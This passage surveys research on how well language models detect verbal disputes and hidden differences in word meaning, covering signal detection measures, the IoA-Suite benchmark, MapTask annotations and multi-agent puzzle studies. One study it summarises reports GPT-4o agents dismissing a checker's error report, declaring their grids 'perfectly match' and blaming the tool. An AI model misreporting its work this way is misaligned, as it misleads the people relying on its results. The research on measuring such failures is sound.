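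The edited dialogue fits the partly verbal version as well as the substantive one. Anna thinks Sue knew the right time, but she hasn't shown whether that matters to her use of "lie". She can show this by adding "If she'd thought it was nine, it wouldn't be" in the substantive version, and "Even if she'd thought it was nine, it would be" in the partly verbal one. The verbal version then needs an extra sentence of similar length, perhaps about Tom's wait on the platform, so that it isn't always the shortest.

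The controls should include talk about definitions as well as phrases such as "you mean". For example, Ben might ask, "What do you call a lie?" Anna could reply, "Saying something you don't believe," and Ben could agree before they go back to arguing about the timetable. Every key term should also appear in both kinds of dispute. If "lie" appears only in verbal disputes and "murderer" only in substantive ones, the model can learn to tell the disputes apart by those words alone.

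Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of careful matching in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, which studied programming instructions rather than disputes. They rewrote clear instructions to make them ambiguous while keeping the underlying task the same. Checking and revising 1,312 of the rewrites by hand took more than 246 hours. Average length changed by less than 3%, but perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose by about 18% in one set and by 4% to 5% in the other two. Texts of similar length can therefore still differ in how predictable they are to a model.

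A tester can look for such leaks by giving a simple program only the word counts, sentence lengths and punctuation of each dialogue. If the program can tell verbal disputes from controls better than chance, the dialogues need more editing.

### Hits and false alarms

When the test includes both kinds of dispute, the tester can measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of verbal disputes that the model flags as verbal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control disputes that it wrongly flags as verbal. Neither rate measures whether the model found the right word or suggested a useful repair, so the tester must score those separately.

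Suppose two imaginary models each read 100 verbal and 100 substantive disputes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal disputes flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Substantive disputes flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.95 | 0.38 |

Model A does much better on the verbal disputes alone, but Model B has higher overall accuracy because it gets 90 of the substantive disputes right and Model A gets only 40.

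Accuracy still mixes two things, namely how well a model tells the two kinds of dispute apart and how readily it flags anything at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates them. It assumes that each dispute gives the model some amount of evidence that the dispute is verbal, and that the model flags it when the evidence passes a threshold. Verbal disputes give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives these formulas for a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate FA:

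d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. For Model A, d′ is 1.645 − 0.253, or 1.39. For Model B, it is 0.524 − (−1.282), or 1.81. A model that flags the same share of both groups has a d′ of zero, however high its hit rate. The formula doesn't work if a model flags every item or none, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total.

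Model A's negative criterion means that it flags disputes readily, while Model B's positive one means that it is more cautious. Model A would not do as well as Model B just by being more careful. If it raised its threshold until it flagged only 10 of the substantive disputes, its d′ of 1.39 implies that it would catch about 54 of the verbal ones, while Model B catches 70.

The criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI after being told what share were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. A tester should therefore tell every model the same thing about how many disputes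 are verbal, or vary the stated share and measure the effect. Otherwise, two models with the same ability could get quite different hit rates just because they guessed different shares.

These formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally within both groups, which may not be true because some verbal disputes are obvious and others are well hidden. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends asking for confidence ratings instead of a yes or no. Each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold, giving several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. A tester can use these pairs to compute a measure of sensitivity without assuming anything about how the evidence is distributed.

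### When few disputes are verbal

Half of the disputes in this test are verbal, but the share in ordinary life is probably lower. If it were one in ten, then 100 of every 1,000 disputes would be verbal and 900 would not. Model A would flag 95 of the verbal disputes and 540 of the others, so 95 of its 635 flags would be correct, or about 15%. Model B would flag 70 of the verbal disputes and 90 of the others, so 70 of its 160 flags would be correct, or about 44%.

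Model A's flags would be right more often than wrong only if at least 39% of disputes were verbal. For Model B, the threshold is 12.5%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never flags anything would be right on 90% of these disputes, while Model B would be right on only 88%.

One in ten is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies by subject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to compare the arguments of podcast guests with opposing views on the risks of AI. On whether AI threatens human existence, about 4% of the basic points of disagreement were over definitions, and the rest were over causes, forecasts, current facts and values. In the debate about jobs, almost none were over definitions. These are shares of points of disagreement, not of whole disputes. They may also be too low, because speakers left about 40% of their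 definitional premises unstated and the models had to infer them. If only 4% of disputes were verbal, Model A's flags would be right about 6% of the time and Model B's about 23%.

When verbal disputes are rare, small errors in measuring the false-alarm rate matter a lot. Ten false alarms in 100 controls are compatible with a true rate between about 5.5% and 17%. If one dispute in ten is verbal, a flag from Model B could therefore be right between 31% and 59% of the time. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a flag should write extra controls, even if they end up outnumbering the verbal disputes in the test.

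### False alarms in existing tests

No published test appears to report how often models wrongly call a substantive dispute verbal. The closest measurements, from related tasks, suggest that Model A is the more realistic of the two.

Yang and colleagues gave models clear programming instructions and ambiguous rewrites of them, and asked whether each was ambiguous. Precision, the share of flags that were right, stayed near 50%. On one set, where the ambiguity came from a word with two meanings, Claude 3.5 caught 97% of the ambiguous versions with a precision of 50.8%. If the set contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, Claude must also have flagged about 94% of the clear ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

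*Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested nine models on detecting logical fallacies, including equivocation. The models missed almost no fallacies, but all nine had high false-positive rates. Models that reason step by step before answering raised even more false alarms than the others. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. The fallacies came from a Reddit forum of joke science questions and the 502 sound sentences came from ordinary web pages, so the two groups were only loosely matched. The difference in style should have made them easier to tell apart, yet the models still flagged many of the sound sentences.

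Liu and colleagues asked nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the hidden disagreements in a conversation. Precision ranged from 20% to 36%. Every conversation contained at least two planted mismatches, so the results can't show what the models would have reported for a conversation with none.

All three tasks told the models what kind of problem to look for. *Socrates or Smartypants* suggests that this may lead models to assume the problem is there. A leading question such as "Are Anna and Ben using a word in different senses?" could have the same effect, raising both hits and false alarms. A tester should therefore try both the leading question and an open one, on the controls as well as on the disputes with planted differences.

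## Mismatches hidden beneath apparent agreement

Two people can use a word differently and never argue about it. A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it," and the engineer agrees. The lead means Lua-Torch, an old machine-learning library that the client still uses. The engineer spends the week learning PyTorch, its modern successor, and isn't ready to take over the code.

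Liu and colleagues open their study with this example. They call it an illusion of alignment, where "alignment" means agreement between the people talking. When a word causes the illusion, as it does here, this is the verbal agreement that Koch describes. In *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, the philosopher Arne Naess (2005) considers a very simple form, in which one person utters a sentence and another nods or says "sure". Clearer speech would not have helped the engineer. As Abbaschian points out, two people can receive the same signal and still give it different meanings, because each interprets it with private knowledge.

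Someone overhearing a dispute can at least tell that something is wrong. In the Torch conversation, the speakers never contradict each other, so a model has to suspect a problem that neither of them does. Liu and colleagues built IoA-Suite, short for "illusion of alignment", to test this ability.

### Building the conversations

Each conversation starts from the title and abstract of a real scholarly paper, a professional field such as law or medicine, and a type of meeting such as planning or troubleshooting. From these, GPT-5.4 invents a meeting between two people. Each person gets a public profile with their role and expertise, a private agenda of goals they don't mention, and three to five tacit assumptions they wouldn't think to mention.

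GPT-5.4 also writes down two to four mismatches before there is any dialogue. For each, it records the shared phrase, what each person takes it to mean, and why neither will notice the difference. At least one mismatch must be definitional, meaning the two people use the same term for different things, as with "Torch". The others can be about things like how far a task extends or what counts as success.

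Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to avoid anything a competent team would discuss anyway, such as which dataset to use. They wanted details that both people consider too obvious to mention. They also discouraged mismatches in which one person merely cares more about something than the other does.

GPT-5.4 then writes the dialogue, giving each turn a private thought and a spoken line. The speakers can spell out what they mean in their thoughts but never aloud, and they can't openly debate a planted mismatch. GPT-5.4 also grades the mismatches and, later, the finished dialogue. Anything that scores below full marks gets one rewrite, and Liu and colleagues discard it if the rewrite also falls short. This left 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing, with no source paper appearing in more than one set.

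### Finding a mismatch by asking questions

The most obvious test is to show a model the transcript and ask it to list the hidden disagreements, which Liu and colleagues call direct prompting. In their alternative, the model writes multiple-choice probe questions, and each participant answers them separately. Nobody has to judge whether two different choices conflict, as they would with free-text answers.

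The model that writes the questions, which Liu and colleagues call the prober, receives only the spoken lines and the public profiles. It has to write all its questions before it receives any answers. Since the participants are fictional, another model, Gemini-3-Flash, answers for each of them. When answering for one person, it has access to that person's agenda, assumptions and private thoughts, but not the other person's.

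A badly worded question can split two people who agree, so different answers are not enough. GPT-5.4 therefore applies what Liu and colleagues call a validity filter. A question passes if the different answers reflect a real difference between the participants, if they didn't already air that difference in the meeting, and if no earlier question covered it. GPT-5.4 then checks whether the question matches a planted mismatch. Every question ends up in one of three categories:

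| Category | What happened | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | The answers differ, and the question passes the filter and matches a planted mismatch | Counts as right |
| B | The answers differ and the question passes the filter, but it matches no planted mismatch | Doesn't count |
| C | The answers agree, or the question fails the filter | Counts as wrong |

The scores for one dialogue are then:

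Precision = A / (A + C)

Recall = planted mismatches matched by at least one category A question / all planted mismatches

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Category B holds the unplanned differences. Nobody knows how many a dialogue contains, so recall can't include them. They are also fairly rare. As a prober, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 5.8 questions per dialogue, of which only 0.36 fell into category B.

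In one test dialogue, Nina, the head of research at an investment firm, and Daniel, its head of product strategy, plan a proposal based on a recent study. They agree on an "internal pilot" that will use "the same signals" as the study, show "clear economic gains" and feature the "attention model". Each of these four phrases has a planted difference in meaning. For example, Nina thinks the pilot is a paper portfolio with no real money in it, while Daniel thinks it is an account that invests the firm's own money. Nina uses "economic gains" to mean profits in a simulation that ignores trading costs, while Daniel means profits that would remain after those costs.

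IoA-Prober-8B, a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this job, wrote five questions about the conversation. Two matched planted mismatches, "the same signals" and "clear economic gains". One revealed a real difference that nobody had planted, one repeated an earlier question, and one drew different answers that didn't reflect any important difference. Precision is 2 out of 4 because the unplanted difference is left out of the count. Recall is also 2 out of 4, since four mismatches were planted, and F1 is 50%. If the unplanted difference had counted as right, precision would have been 3 out of 5, or 60%.

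### What the models scored

Liu and colleagues tested nine existing models with both methods. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of them and for IoA-Prober-8B. Liu and colleagues did not report DeepSeek-V3.2's recall on definitional mismatches.

| Model | F1, direct prompting | F1, probe questions | Recall with probe questions, all mismatches | Recall with probe questions, definitional |
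|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 42.9 | 43.6 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 23.3 | 25.8 |
| IoA-Prober-8B | – | 51.8 | 53.9 | 49.1 |

Probe questions beat direct prompting for all nine models, by 13.5 points on average, and improved both precision and recall for each. One likely reason is that asking a question is less demanding. To list a disagreement, the model has to identify that two people differ and how, but in a question it can offer up to four possible readings and let the participants show which ones they hold.

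GPT-5.4 found a slightly higher share of definitional mismatches than of mismatches in general, although Liu and colleagues had expected them to be the hardest to find from cues in the transcript. It did much worse, at 35.8%, when the two people had different instances of the same thing in mind, as Aidan and Evan did with "the election". Looking for ambiguous phrases first and asking only about those lowered the scores.

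Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote fewer questions than GPT-5.4, averaging 3.5 per dialogue compared with 5.8. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade of recall for precision, but Gemini's precision was less than two points higher than GPT-5.4's and its recall was 17 points lower, so it may have stopped asking too soon.

IoA-Prober-8B began as Qwen3-8B, a small open model that scored 28.0%. Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the training dialogues, after removing those in category C. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The model wrote five sets of questions for each dialogue, and the reward for each set was its F1. Imitation alone reached at most 38.1% and reinforcement learning alone 31.3%, while the two together reached 51.8%. This is the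 highest score on the test, but its lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. GPT-5.4 wrote the training and test dialogues under the same instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash answered for the participants in both. IoA-Prober-8B could therefore have learned where GPT-5.4 tends to hide a mismatch. That can't explain all of the improvement, because IoA-Prober-8B also found disagreements that participants in real meetings confirmed.

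Its questions also helped teams of AI agents. Liu and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-8B discuss programming tasks and, separately, problems from HiddenBench, which gives each agent information that the others lack. When the agents answered a probe question differently, they had to discuss it further. This raised their success rate from 21.6% to 25.0% on the programming tasks and from 24.6% to 35.4% on HiddenBench. These are gains of only five tasks out of 148 and seven problems out of 65, but extra discussion doesn't seem to explain them. Agents that had to look for hidden disagreements themselves added more than seven rounds of discussion per HiddenBench problem and solved just one more problem.

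### Whether the transcript contains the answer

Liu and colleagues found that reading the participants' private agendas and assumptions helped two other models even more than it helped GPT-5.4. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| What the prober could read | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and public profiles | 49.5 | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus private thoughts | 74.1 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
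| The same, plus private agendas and assumptions | 82.0 | 82.0 | 75.8 |
| All of these | 84.4 | 82.1 | 76.4 |

The paper draws two conclusions that don't fit together well. It concludes from the low scores in the first row that finding hidden disagreement is "a capability current models broadly lack", and from the higher scores below it that the models had too little information. But if a transcript contains few signs of a mismatch, even an excellent reader will often miss it, so a low score is weak evidence of how skilled the reader is.

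GPT-5.4 wrote the dialogues and had to include each speaker's interpretation in the private thoughts, so a prober that sees those thoughts mostly has to compare two interpretations that are already written down. The 84.4% shows that GPT-5.4 can usually write a good question once it knows what both people mean. The best score a skilled reader could get from the transcript alone may be much lower, and nobody has measured it.

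A small calculation shows how much lower it might be. Suppose a conversation contains twelve phrases (an invented number) that could each hide a mismatch, and four of them do. If nothing in the transcript distinguishes those four from the rest, the best plan is to ask about all twelve. A prober that writes perfect questions will then find all four mismatches, but only a third of its questions will count as right, so its F1 will be 50%. The closeness to GPT-5.4's score is a coincidence, but the example shows that a prober with perfect skill could still score only about 50%.

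The construction of IoA-Suite doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the mismatches, because the marking criteria don't require it. For Nina and Daniel's "internal pilot", Liu and colleagues write that "the transcript offers no evidence either way".

Other transcripts contain plenty of evidence of a mismatch. In one, a product manager and a data scientist agree to reduce the "redundant output" of a system that flags possible insider trading. The product manager means that the analysts who use the system keep getting the same story as separate cases. The data scientist means repeated links in the network of people and trades that the system uses. She keeps talking about the analysts and their workload, while he keeps talking about the network. A careful reader could notice this, just as a reader of the train dialogue could notice that Anna and Ben give different kinds of reasons. IoA-Prober-8B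 found all four planted mismatches in this conversation and scored 89%.

GPT-5.4 scored zero on the same conversation, partly because of the filter. Three of its twelve questions matched planted mismatches and drew different answers, but the filter rejected them because the data scientist's remarks had already made the differences partly visible. Yet the filter accepted IoA-Prober-8B's questions about the same two mismatches as properly hidden. Such a rejection penalizes a model twice, since the question counts as wrong and the mismatch counts as missed.

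The rule suits a tool meant to show people what their meeting overlooked, but in a test of how well a model reads a transcript, it penalises the model for finding the mismatches with the most evidence. It also affected IoA-Prober-8B, and accounts for 149 of that model's 652 category C questions on the test set.

Missing information can't explain all the low scores either. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 read the same transcripts, but GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 points higher. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by nearly 24 points, even though it got no additional information at test time. Whatever it learned, the transcripts had enough information for a much higher score than it first got.

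A better question would have found even the "internal pilot" mismatch, although nobody could have known from the transcript that it existed. A prober with some knowledge of finance could have asked whether the pilot would use real money. GPT-5.4 found the right phrase and asked what the pilot would produce, but one of its options was a "seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy". That covers both an account with money in it and a portfolio on paper, so it isn't surprising that Nina and Daniel both chose it.

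Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, show how one could calculate a limit on what words alone reveal. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the words, and C the context. Write H for uncertainty, measured in bits. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has heard the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

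Here H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context, and I(M; C | U) is the part that the context would remove. If there are N possible meanings, the chance p of recovering the right one from the words alone obeys

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(N − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of an event that happens with probability p. The limit applies to any reader of the text, however capable. For example, suppose that "internal pilot" has four possible readings. If the transcript leaves all four equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits and no reader can pick the right one more than 25% of the time. If the transcript reduces the uncertainty to one bit, the limit rises to about 81%.

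This limit doesn't directly apply to IoA-Suite. Cheng and Cotterell consider a single message between two people who share a context, whereas Nina and Daniel misunderstand each other because their contexts differ. A prober also has an easier task than working out what Nina means, because it only needs to find a question that she and Daniel would answer differently.

It would be more practical to keep a transcript and change the private notes so that both people mean the same thing. Nina and Daniel could still say every line of their conversation if they both had a paper portfolio in mind. No reader could tell this version from the original, so the same question about the pilot would count as right in one and wrong in the other. A tester could estimate how much evidence the transcripts contain by checking how many mismatches allow this switch without making the dialogue unnatural.

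People who work in the relevant fields could also write probe questions from the transcripts, so that the models' scores could be compared with human scores. The human scores might not be high, because people find overhearing difficult too. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which listeners matched picture cards to a speaker's descriptions. Listeners who could talk to the speaker were almost always right. Overhearers, who heard every word but couldn't reply, were right about 80% of the time in the first round and 90% by the fourth. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites similar evidence from group conversations. IoA-Suite is probably harder than the card experiment, because its participants have misunderstood each other, while the speaker and listener in the experiment had not.

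In real work, people often discover such a mismatch when one of them produces something. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. Both versions fit the request, and the first draft shows the difference at once. A version of IoA-Suite could likewise give the prober a sample of what each person did after the meeting, such as the engineer's notes on PyTorch. The prober would then have some evidence without seeing the participants' private thoughts.

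Stronger models might also find more in the existing transcripts. Liu and colleagues published their results in August 2026, and newer models are already in use. *Voices as Handles* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 could count the speakers in transcripts of 120 conversations without speaker labels. It was exactly right for about 34% of them and within one for 72%, so the unlabeled transcripts still contained some information about the speakers. No scores for newer models on IoA-Suite appear to have been published. A much higher score would show that the transcripts contain evidence that GPT-5.4 couldn't use. Another score near 50% could mean that the models lack skill or that the transcripts lack evidence.

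## Tasks that give the parties different knowledge

In IoA-Suite, a model invents both speakers and everything they say. An author can also plant a mismatch by giving two real people different information and letting them talk. They choose their own words, but the author knows in advance where they are likely to misunderstand each other.

The best-known example is the HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations from 1991. Two people each have a map that the other can't see. One of them, the giver, describes a route marked on their map so that the other, the follower, can draw it. The maps show landmarks such as a caravan park and an old mill, but the two maps in each pair differ by design. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, count 267 landmark names across the 16 pairs of maps, of which about half don't match. Ninety-nine landmarks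 appear on only one map. Another 20 names belong to ten landmarks that are named differently on the two maps, such as "old mill" on one and "mill wheel" on the other. The other 16 mismatched landmarks appear twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's.

Those duplicates can easily mislead people. Suppose the giver's map has a parked van near the top and another near the bottom, but the follower's has only the bottom one. The giver says "go to the parked van", meaning the top one. The follower sees a single van, has no reason to ask which, and heads for the bottom of the map. The designers made this misunderstanding more likely by placing the van that only the giver has closer to the route than the shared one.

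### What each person took the words to mean

Different maps don't guarantee a misunderstanding, because the two people may discover the second van immediately. The maps alone therefore aren't enough to make the answer key, and someone also has to work out from each conversation what each person had in mind.

The original annotations make this difficult because they identify landmarks by name, so the two parked vans count as one landmark and the "old mill" and "mill wheel" count as two. Li and colleagues gave every landmark on every map its own label. They then recorded, for each expression that refers to a landmark, which one the speaker meant and which one the listener thought was meant.

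Their procedure asks five questions in order:

1. Is the speaker only asking whether a landmark exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the conversation show how the listener took the expression?
3. Did the listener follow it without asking for a repeat or an explanation?
4. Did the listener connect it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine it?

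Based on the answers, each expression is classified as aligned if both people have the same landmark in mind, misunderstood if they have different ones in mind, and pending if the listener hasn't yet settled on one.

One conversation passes through all three. The giver's map has two vast meadows, and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one, and confirms that it is "a vast meadow" when the follower asks. They now have different meadows in mind. The follower then says that the meadow is just below the blacksmith's, which is true only of the upper one. The giver accepts this, so both now mean the upper meadow. Later the giver returns to the lower meadow, and the follower can't find it. The misunderstanding came back because they had repaired it without discovering that there were two meadows.

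GPT-5 annotated 13,077 expressions in this way. One of the researchers checked 504 of them and found at least one mistake in 5.6%. Abbaschian regards the findings as only "suggestive" because a language model did the annotating.

About 72.1% of the expressions were aligned, 26.0% were pending, and 1.8% (239) were misunderstood. Duplicated landmarks accounted for 115 of the 239, although they made up only 7% of the expressions. Many of the other misunderstandings involved similar names, such as "white mountain" and "slate mountain".

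The first count of misunderstandings was much higher, at 924, because it included people who said "old mill" and "mill wheel" for the same place. Li and colleagues moved 685 of these cases to the aligned group because they judged that such people usually agree quickly on what they are talking about. That is reasonable for a study of reference, but it removes most of the misunderstandings that came from words alone. Landmarks with two names had the longest series of mentions, averaging 10.7 per conversation compared with 8.2 for landmarks that matched. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra turns people needed to sort out the names.

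### A model that overhears the conversation

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) turns these annotations into a test. A model is given part of a conversation with one expression marked and must answer whether both people take it to mean the same landmark. The correct answer is "yes" for aligned expressions and "no" for pending and misunderstood ones. The prompt includes a warning that the maps may differ even if the conversation sounds smooth.

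The researchers varied how much of the conversation the model could read and what information it had about the maps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts images, when it read from the start of the conversation to the end of the current stretch of the route. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The last row gives the calculated scores for a model that always answers "yes".

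| What the model had besides the conversation | Macro-F1 | Recall, aligned | Recall, not aligned | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.677 | 0.515 |
| Both maps | 0.671 | 0.822 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| Giver's map only | 0.669 | 0.879 | 0.436 | 0.791 |
| Follower's map only | 0.650 | 0.872 | 0.408 | 0.794 |
| List of landmark names | 0.636 | 0.756 | 0.533 | 0.675 |
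| Names and a description of the differences | 0.668 | 0.810 | 0.528 | 0.716 |
| Blank images | 0.407 | 0.220 | 0.910 | 0.184 |
| Maps with unrelated landmarks | 0.402 | 0.222 | 0.884 | 0.193 |
| *Always "yes"* | 0.419 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using both maps together raised macro-F1 from 0.591 to 0.671. But recall on the expressions that weren't aligned fell from 0.677 to 0.518, so the model missed almost half of them.

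Accuracy alone would not show this. Always answering "yes" is right 72.1% of the time, because that is the share of aligned expressions, but it never finds a misunderstanding and its macro-F1 is only about 0.42. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 61.4% of the time from the conversation alone, which is worse than always answering "yes", and 73.7% of the time with both maps, which is less than two points better.

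Li and colleagues conclude that the maps make the model over-predict alignment. The images themselves don't seem to be responsible, since the model said "yes" less than 20% of the time when it received blank images or maps with landmarks from an unrelated pair. A written list of the landmarks had almost the same effect as the real maps. They think the model mistakes what the two people could share for what they do share. For example, a van on both maps is a possible common reference, but the two people still have to establish it by talking.

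The written descriptions are the more convincing of these controls because they gave the model usable information, and its answers still moved in the same direction as they did with the maps. A model given a grey square instead of a map may answer "no" because it can't find the landmark, which would explain why blank images produced far fewer "yes" answers than no images.

"Over-predict" is less clearly the right word, because with both maps the model said "yes" to 72.7% of the expressions, almost exactly the true share. Without the maps, it said "yes" to only 51.5%. In signal detection terms, with "not aligned" as the signal, the figures in the table imply that the maps helped the model tell the two kinds of expression apart (d′ rose from about 0.69 to 0.97) but also made it more reluctant to flag a problem (the criterion moved from −0.12 to 0.44). "Over-predict" fits better when the model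 saw only one map, since it then said "yes" about 79% of the time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the overall rate is close to correct with both maps, and rely partly on the model's confidence instead. When the model received both maps, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.235 to 0.403 on expressions that weren't aligned and shrank from 0.263 to 0.094 on aligned ones. But a general shift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show how the model came to its wrong answers.

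Most of the lost recall came from pending expressions, for example when the follower couldn't find a landmark. Accuracy on these fell from 69.1% to 52.3%. The model caught 47.3% of the 239 real misunderstandings without the maps and 45.6% with both, a difference that could be due to chance. With the follower's map alone, it caught only 25.5%, perhaps because that map shows one van and gives the model as little reason for doubt as it gave the follower. Even with written descriptions noting that a landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, the model caught 36.8%, fewer than from the conversation alone.

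With both maps, macro-F1 rose from 0.630 to 0.671 when the text continued to the end of that stretch of the route instead of stopping at the marked expression. People often reveal a misunderstanding in what they say next, as the follower did by placing the meadow below the blacksmith's.

Li and colleagues tested only five small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and had all of them answer without reasoning first, so the study can't show whether the strongest current models make the same mistake. The maps raised the share of "yes" answers for four of the models but lowered it from 36.8% to 22.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B. With both maps, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-12B had macro-F1 scores of 0.411 and 0.416, slightly below the score for always answering "yes".

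### When the models are the parties

Unlike an overhearer, a participant can ask the follower where the van is. Three studies from 2026 gave language models different information and had them work together.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, had pairs of GPT-4o agents solve four kinds of puzzle, with 100 conversations for each and a limit of 30 turns. Overall, 60.5% of the conversations succeeded:

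| Puzzle | What differs between the agents | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One sees a row of four abstract shapes, and the other has to reproduce it | 34% |
| Map | One sees a map with obstacles, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
| Grid | Both see the same grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scene comparison | Each sees a picture with two different objects missing | 80% |

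None of these puzzles has quite the same trap as the parked van. In the map puzzle, for instance, both agents know that only one of them has a map, so neither is likely to assume they are looking at the same thing. Scene comparison comes closest, because the agents have to find all four differences between their pictures. They did this well, but they knew from the instructions that there were differences to find.

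The agents were much worse at repair. In one tangram game, they learned that two of their four shapes were wrong, tried another incorrect row, and then resubmitted the first. In a grid game, the checking tool reported one remaining error, but both agents decided that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the tool. GPT-4o, used as a judge, labeled agents as failing to use feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones.

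Hernandez and Wilson then told both agents to confirm that they understood each other, change strategy after two failures, and follow several similar rules. The success rate rose to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. GPT-4o could evidently do more to repair its mistakes than it did by default. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may need less prompting.

Agents responded better to failure in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026). Each agent in a pair bought resources from a shared supply to complete projects that only it knew about. The two could send up to five messages each before buying at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither got anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, paired in every combination.

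The agents overdrew the supply in 15.7% of rounds. They hardly ever repeated the same purchases afterwards, and they earned something in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw. They found the best joint result at least once in 81.7% of games.

Language models also judged whether the agents had incompatible beliefs about the rules, the supply or each other's needs. Their instructions excluded cases in which both agents understood the situation but wanted the same resource. This distinction resembles the one between verbal and substantive disputes. The judges found an unresolved mismatch in 21.4% of all rounds and 38.8% of rounds with an overdraw. They found a mismatch that the agents had noticed and repaired in 23.8% of all rounds, but in only 0.9% of rounds with an overdraw.

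The judge counted too many repairs, so the share of mismatches that the agents repaired is probably lower than the roughly one half these figures suggest. In 40 rounds that people also labelled, the judge found repairs in 16 and people found them in six. People found unresolved mismatches in 16 of the same rounds, so their labels put the share repaired closer to a quarter, though 40 rounds are too few for a precise estimate.

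Yao and colleagues also tested one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with each agent able to see the other's projects before they talked. Mismatches fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't improve (52.9% without this information, 50.0% with it). The agents also broke their agreements about as often. A failed negotiation is therefore poor evidence that the agents misunderstood each other, just as an argument is poor evidence that people mean different things by a word.

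A building task suggests the same conclusion. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, showed each of three director agents one side view of a block structure. The directors had to tell a fourth agent, the builder, how to build it. All four agents could see the board, but only the builder could move blocks. Many games began with part of the structure in place, so the score was the gain in completed blocks after 20 turns.

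When GPT-4.1-mini played the builder alone, with all three views and a tool that suggested correct moves, it gained 62 percentage points and nearly finished every structure. When it also played the directors and everyone could see all the views, the team gained only 10 points. Keeping the views private reduced the gain to about 6 points, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the loss came from having to work through instructions, and it occurred even when everyone had the same knowledge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, teams gained about 16 points with shared views and 8 with private ones.

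The builder could ask for clarification instead of moving, but this scored only 1 on a scale from 0 to 6. An illegal move scored 0 and any legal move scored at least 2, so a builder that put the wrong block in a legal place scored higher than one that asked what a director meant. VanderHoeven and colleagues also counted requests for clarification as failures when they calculated how often moves failed. Their results can't show whether a builder that asked at the right time was good at repair.

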